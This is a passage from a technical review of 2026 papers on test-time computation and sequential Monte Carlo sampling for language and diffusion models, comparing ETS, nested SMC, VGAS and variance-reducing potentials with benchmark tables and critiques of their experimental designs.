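The order reversed on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Qwen3-8B could write up to 6,144 tokens, and the scores are averages over 32 runs.

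| Method | Time | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 16.25 |
| GRPO | 1 | 21.57 |
| Beam search | 1.64 | 16.46 |
| ETS-IS | 2.82 | 22.40 |
| Best-of-N | 3.34 | 18.23 |
| ETS | 4.03 | 18.54 |

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of samples. Generating thousands of tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model takes so long that ETS could use only a few candidates and completions. With the small model writing the completions, ETS-IS examined many more samples in less time. The two methods therefore differed in the number of samples as well as the estimator. The 3.9-point difference is also little more than one problem out of 30, and repeating the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

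Long completions should be the worst case for importance weights. In the earlier example, where the second moment is 1.01 per token, the second moment for the whole completion reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, so a few completions dominate the estimate. The choice of candidate may then depend as much on how the two models differ as on the reward. ETS-IS might have done well because of its extra votes, or because the ratio gives more weight to text that is more probable under the larger model. Running it without the ratio would help distinguish these explanations.

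### Fast-dLLM as the proposal for LLaDA

Fast-dLLM saves time partly by reusing LLaDA's internal results. It computes the results for the other blocks once, reuses them while it fills the current block, and recomputes everything when that block is finished. The reused results are only approximate, because filling one mask in LLaDA changes the results at every other position. An autoregressive model can reuse its results for earlier tokens exactly, because later tokens never affect them. Fast-dLLM also reduces the number of network runs by filling several high-confidence positions at once.

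LLaDA's ordinary sampler still writes the candidates, and Fast-dLLM only completes them. On three benchmarks, ETS and ETS-IS had the same M, K and I, so the effect of the faster completions is easy to see:

| Benchmark | Time, ETS | Time, ETS-IS | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.9 | 17.2 | −2 of 1,319 |
| GPQA | 57.1 | 19.1 | −8 of 198 |
| HumanEval | 47.7 | 21.6 | −1 of 164 |

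Fast-dLLM reduced running time by between 44 and 67 percent with little loss of accuracy outside GPQA, even though the likelihood ratio meant to correct its completions is not clearly defined for this filling rule. ETS-IS was about half a point more accurate than best-of-N and slightly faster, but Li and colleagues used Fast-dLLM only with ETS-IS. Majority voting over answers from Fast-dLLM would also have been faster, and might have closed that gap.

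### Larger models and replications

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may gain less. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a large collection of documents, ran agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 four times each and took the most common answer. Agents that were more accurate in a single run gained less from the vote. ETS shows the same tendency, adding 10.8 points to Qwen3-1.7B's average and 8.5 to Qwen3-8B's.

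Extra computation might instead let a small model replace a larger one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that researchers have compared these two options only in narrow settings. The ETS scores allow one such comparison. Qwen3-1.7B with ETS averaged 54.76 percent, below the 60.57 percent that Qwen3-8B averaged with a single answer. The small model matched the larger one only on MATH500, where it could generate as many tokens as 172.5 answers would take. Because it has about a fifth of the parameters, that is up to 37 times the computation the larger model needs for one answer.

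No independent replication of the ETS results is known. Li and colleagues published their code and in May 2026 added the AIME24 evaluation for every method, so others can repeat the tests. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to check the conference's papers with coding agents in July and August, but nobody appears to have attempted ETS as a result. ETS has not become a standard baseline either. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) tested LLaDA on MATH500 and HumanEval in November and compared its method with three others, none of them ETS. The most informative replication would choose the settings on separate problems, allow answers of at least 1,024 tokens, and include majority voting over the GRPO model's answers.

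## May to October 2026: lowering the noise of the estimate

ETS usually estimates each energy term from three completions, so the estimate is noisy. Drawing more completions would reduce the noise but take more computation. Between May and October 2026, four papers aimed to steady the sampler with less computation than that. One method retrains the proposal between rounds, another compares several next steps for every particle, a third smooths the gradients that guide a diffusion model, and the fourth corrects the average after sampling has finished.

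A steadier estimate is useful for generation only if it leads to better text, but none of the four papers measured both the variance of an energy-term estimate and the quality of the generated text. The first three scored finished outputs, and the fourth measured variance without steering any text.

### Improving the proposal in limited steps

Like the method of Zhao and colleagues, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* trains a twist function and uses it to propose each step. It learns the twist over several rounds. In each round, it generates 16 texts, weights them by exp(reward/λ) with a correction for the current proposal, and trains a small network to make the high-weight texts more likely.

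Training on the raw weights is risky when the proposal is still far from the target. Suppose one of the 16 texts has a reward 0.5 higher than the other 15, which all score the same. At λ = 0.1, the value used for text, its weight is e⁵ (about 148) times that of each other text. It holds 91 percent of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.2. The network would learn to reproduce that one text, and the next round would search mainly around it.

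The method therefore limits how far each round can move. Let *P* be the current proposal, a distribution over whole generation paths. The next target is the distribution *q* that comes closest to the tilted distribution while satisfying KL(*q* ‖ *P*) ≤ ε. The solution raises every weight to a power τ between 0 and 1:

$$q(y) \propto P(y)\, w(y)^{\tau}.$$

With τ = 0 the proposal is unchanged, and with τ = 1 it becomes the tilted distribution. The divergence from *P* grows steadily with τ, so the program can solve for the τ at which the divergence reaches ε. If the tilted distribution lies within ε, then τ = 1. The text experiments used ε = 0.2 nats. For the 16 texts above, this limit cuts the leading text's share from 91 to 26 percent and raises the effective sample size to 9.5.

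In the two-opening example, an exact first round with this limit raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.20 to 0.48 and lowers the relative variance of the remaining weights from 1.65 to 0.21. The tilted distribution is then within 0.2 nats, so the second round reaches the full 0.71. The paper proves that the variance always falls when the update is exact. A trained network only approximates the update, and a second theorem guarantees progress only if the approximation error is smaller than the gain.

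The printed algorithm also differs from this derivation. The weights are correct for paths drawn from the current proposal, but the algorithm uses paths that a particle system has already resampled by weight. Weighting them again counts some of the reward twice, much as in the particle Gibbs algorithm of Dang and colleagues.

The main experiment on text used MDLM, the 170-million-parameter diffusion model from the Feynman–Kac steering tests, with 15 prompts and 900 generated texts. The trust-region method ran three rounds of 16 particles, and Feynman–Kac steering ran 48 particles at once. In the table, the reward is either low perplexity alone or a mixture of perplexity and a grammar classifier's score. The last column is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

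| Perplexity model | Method | Reward | Perplexity | Grammar score | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feynman–Kac steering | Perplexity | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 | Feynman–Kac steering | Mixture | 31.1 | 0.710 | 0.820 |
| GPT-2 | Trust-region method | Mixture | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Feynman–Kac steering | Perplexity | 10.2 | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Feynman–Kac steering | Mixture | 11.7 | 0.739 | 0.736 |
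| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trust-region method | Mixture | 9.9 | 0.712 | 0.627 |

The main comparison gave the trust-region method and steering different rewards. When steering also uses the mixture, the trust-region method's lead in GPT-2 perplexity shrinks from 6.9 to 1.4, and its lead in grammar almost disappears. With Qwen2.5, each method does better on one of the two measures. The trust-region texts are less varied in both cases. No experiment tested the trust-region method without the limit on each round, so how much the limit contributes is unknown.

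### Several next steps for every particle

Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, train nothing. Their sampler keeps N particles, draws M candidates for the next step of each one, and estimates each candidate's energy term ψ from K one-step guesses at the finished text. At every diffusion step:

1. Each particle $x$ draws candidates $x'_1, \dots, x'_M$ from the reference model and gives each the weight $v_j = \psi(x'_j)/\psi(x)$.
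2. The particle moves to one candidate, chosen with probability proportional to $v_j$.
3. The particle's own weight becomes the average of the M values $v_j$.
4. The sampler resamples the N particles by these weights.

Ordinary SMC has M = 1, so it weights a particle using a single random next step. Averaging over M candidate next steps makes the weight less noisy, and the choice in step 2 moves the particle toward the better candidates. With a single particle, steps 1 and 2 are the same as a guidance step of ETS, except that ETS generates its completions in full instead of guessing them in one step.

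The denominator ψ(x) cancels when the sampler compares candidates from the same particle, but not when it compares particles with different parents. An earlier tutorial by Uehara and colleagues described an algorithm, also called nested SMC, that leaves the denominator out. A particle with a high forecast then gains weight for that forecast again at every step, so the sampler approaches the wrong distribution even with unlimited particles. In a test that steered MDLM toward toxic text, with N = 8, M = 8 and K = 4, 20 percent of the texts from that version were toxic, compared with 70 percent from the corrected one.

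A fully adapted version chooses which parents to copy before it chooses their next steps. Suppose one of two particles has candidates with weights 3 and 2, and the other has two candidates with weight 0.5 each. In the basic version, the first particle moves to one of its candidates, and resampling may then copy that text. In the fully adapted version, each of the two new particles picks the first parent with probability 5/6 and then draws its own candidate. If both pick the first parent, they draw different candidates 48 percent of the time.

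The toxicity reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is toxic, so at λ = 0.1 the weight is that probability to the tenth power. A text rated 90 percent likely to be toxic weighs about 357 times as much as one rated 50 percent. Each figure in the table is the percentage of toxic texts among 150, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

| N | K | Ordinary SMC | Nested, M = 8 | Fully adapted, M = 8 |
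|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 39 | 40 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 4 | 57 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | 16 | 67 | 74 | 74 |

Nesting helps at every setting, but doubling the number of particles helps more. The benefit of raising M also levels off quickly. With N = 8 and K = 4, the nested sampler reached 57 percent at M = 1, 71 percent at M = 8 and 70 percent at M = 32. With four particles and K = 4, a second classifier not used for steering also labeled more texts toxic from the nested methods (31 and 39 percent) than from ordinary SMC (19 percent). At the largest setting in the table, it labeled 59 percent of the texts toxic for all three methods, so the remaining lead there appeared only on the classifier that supplied the reward.

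The fully adapted version had a clear lead only when the reward covered a long passage. When the classifier scored 300 tokens instead of 50, ordinary SMC fell from 57 to 29 percent and nested SMC from 70 to 30, while the fully adapted version fell from 68 to 47.

For fluency, nested SMC with four particles reached a perplexity of 42.3, against 49.0 for ordinary SMC. But this comparison is weak, because the nested runs generated 100 tokens and the baselines may not have. The three baseline perplexities are identical to those of Singhal and colleagues, which suggests they come from that earlier test on 50-token texts.

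Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of network runs. They counted N runs per diffusion step for each method, because the M candidates all come from predictions the network has already made. That count holds only if the guesses for each candidate also reuse the parent's predictions, which do not reflect the tokens the candidate has just filled in. A fresh prediction for every candidate would take N × M runs per step, or 32 with N = 4 and M = 8. Ordinary SMC with eight particles already does better than nested SMC with four.

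### Smoother gradients and a moving temperature

Some samplers for diffusion models use the gradient of the reward to change the network's predictions before drawing a token. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) combines this guidance with SMC and tries to make both steadier.

The network gives every possible token a score at each masked position. A sampler can draw a token by adding random Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the token with the highest total. A tiny change in the scores rarely changes which token is chosen, so the true gradient of this choice is almost always zero. The usual shortcut replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of tokens to compute a gradient. That gradient depends on all the noise values, including differences that did not affect which token was chosen.

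VGAS keeps the winning token fixed, draws new noise several times under the condition that the same token wins, and averages the gradients. For a gradient estimate *g* and R redraws, the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{R}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \text{token})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{token}]\big).$$

The first part shrinks as R grows, but the second remains. The average of *g* does not change, so the shortcut is still biased. The redraws need no further network runs or reward calls, and Kim used eight for DNA and proteins. Rewards without a gradient, such as whether a program passes or fails, need another estimator. For these, VGAS draws several samples and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the sampler raises the scores of tokens in the first sample and lowers those in the other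 two.

The second change rescales the weights used in resampling. Most SMC samplers weight a particle by exp(Δ/α), where Δ is the latest change in its forecast reward and α is a fixed temperature. But the spread of Δ across particles shrinks as a text fills in, by a factor of 3.7 for DNA and 27.7 for small molecules. VGAS instead divides Δ by ασ, where σ is the current standard deviation of Δ. With α = 0.5, a particle whose Δ is one standard deviation above the average always gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of an average one.

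With 20 particles on DNA, a fixed temperature of 0.1 gave an effective sample size of about 3 for most of the run. A fixed temperature of 2 kept it above 18, so there was almost no selection. The adaptive version ended at about 7.

The moving temperature also changes the target. With a fixed α, the changes in forecast add up to the final reward, so a text's weight doesn't depend on the path taken to it. With a moving α, an improvement late in the DNA runs counts about four times as much as an equal improvement early, and two identical texts can have different weights. VGAS also omits the weight that would correct for its guided proposal, so the reward is counted twice, in the guidance and in the selection. Kim shows that with a fixed temperature the result is still roughly a tilted distribution, with a smaller effective λ, but the error bound grows with the length of the text.

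The next table shows the effect of adding the components one at a time. The DNA reward is the predicted activity of a gene-regulating sequence, and the protein reward is predicted stability.

| Sampler | DNA | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 6.21 | 0.64 |
| With averaged gradients | 6.35 | 0.70 |
| With SMC selection as well | 6.84 | 0.85 |
| With the moving temperature as well | 7.33 | 1.29 |

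On DNA, most of the gain came from stronger selection, and less noisy gradients contributed little. Going back to ordinary gradients in the full method lowered the reward only from 7.33 to 7.23, which is within the variation between runs. On a small grid where the exact target is known, the gain came from the gradients instead. Averaging them cut the distance from the target from 0.077 to 0.025, and adding adaptive selection left it at 0.025.

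That selection also made the outputs repetitive. With resampling at every step, only 49 percent of the DNA sequences were distinct. Resampling every eight steps raised this to 99 percent but lowered the reward to 6.54. Kim did not run experiments on text, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to language.

### Correcting the average after sampling

When a language model writes a completion, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary Monte Carlo estimation uses only the tokens it drew. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use the other probabilities to reduce the variance. Their method needs a potential φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to a partial text. (It is unrelated to the potentials in Feynman–Kac steering.)

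The two-opening example works as a two-token text. The first token is A or B, and the second makes the answer correct or wrong. Let $f(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, which is 10 or 1, and write ∅ for the empty text. For any φ,

$$f(y) = \varphi(\varnothing) + \big[\varphi(y_1) - \varphi(\varnothing)\big] + \big[f(y) - \varphi(y_1)\big],$$

because the added terms cancel. Now replace each bracket by its average over the token drawn at that step. The average of φ(y₁) is 0.8φ(A) + 0.2φ(B), and the average of f(y) after the first token is E(y₁), which is 1.9 or 6.4. The corrected estimate is therefore

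$$\hat f = 0.8\,\varphi(A) + 0.2\,\varphi(B) + E(y_1) - \varphi(y_1).$$

On average, the last term cancels the first two, which leaves 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 2.8. The mean is right for any φ, while the variance depends on how well φ predicts the energy term:

| φ(A) | φ(B) | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 1 or 10 | 1 or 10 | 2.8 | 12.96 |
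| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 1.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 29.16 |

Making this replacement at every token of a longer text also leaves the mean unchanged, for the same reason. The ideal potential is the energy term, so a network that predicts this term well could serve as a twist during sampling or as a correction afterward.

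The last row shows that a bad potential can make the estimate worse, and natural choices can too. Amini and colleagues had earlier claimed that a correction of this kind never raises the variance when estimating a KL divergence. Re and colleagues found a two-token case in which every sampled text gives the same value, 0.69, so plain sampling has no variance, while the corrected estimate is 0.14 or 1.24 with equal probability. As a safeguard, they mix the plain and corrected estimates. With the best mixing proportion, the variance is never higher than the plain estimate's, but they have to choose that proportion on separate samples to keep the mean exact.

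The size of the reduction depended on the quantity:

| Quantity | Variance relative to the usual estimate |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, entropy and five other losses | 0.06 to 0.99 |
| Frequency of particular phrases, at equal cost | median 0.012 |
| Chance that a watermark detector fires | median 0.64 |
| Distribution of readability scores | median 0.88 |

The first two quantities are sums over tokens or short phrases, so a good potential is easy to write down. Most rewards depend on the whole answer and are closer to the last two. For the readability scores, Re and colleagues trained the potentials on the samples themselves. Without the potentials, the median 12 percent reduction would have taken about 0.9 million texts on top of the 6.68 million.

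The correction also works with completions from a draft model, but the importance weights still add noise even when the potential is exact. For the draft model that completes opening B correctly with probability 0.3, the exact potential lowers the variance from 79.3 to 17.6, compared with 19.4 for sampling from the reference model without the correction.

Re and colleagues did not use their estimates to guide generation, and their derivation covers only autoregressive models. In ETS, the estimate for each candidate comes from very few completions, and the expected reward can differ from prompt to prompt. A potential for ETS would have to predict well on prompts outside its training data, or ETS would have to train a new one for each prompt.

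### Network runs, reward calls and memory

The four methods save different things. The table compares the first two with ordinary SMC at the same number of generation paths or particles and lists what the other two add.

| Method | Language model runs | Reward calls | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region method | Same | Same | 360 training updates, three rounds in sequence |
| Nested SMC (N = 4, M = 8, K = 4) | Same, or up to 8 times as many | 128 per step instead of 16 | Storage for the candidates |
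| VGAS on DNA (N = 20) | 20 per step | 220 per step, or 420 without reward gradients | Gradients of the reward |
| Potentials | None extra if φ is cheap | Depends on φ | Stored next-token probabilities |

The stored probabilities can take a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 45 completions of 500 tokens need about 2.3 gigabytes. A program that already has a potential can avoid storing the probabilities by computing the corrections during generation.

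None of the three steering papers shows a saving in elapsed time. The trust-region method adds waiting time because each round depends on the one before. Nested SMC and VGAS move work from the language model to the reward function, which helps only when the reward is fast to compute. In Guided Speculative Inference, where the reward model already took a significant part of the running time, eight times as many reward calls would probably add more time than the less noisy estimate saves.
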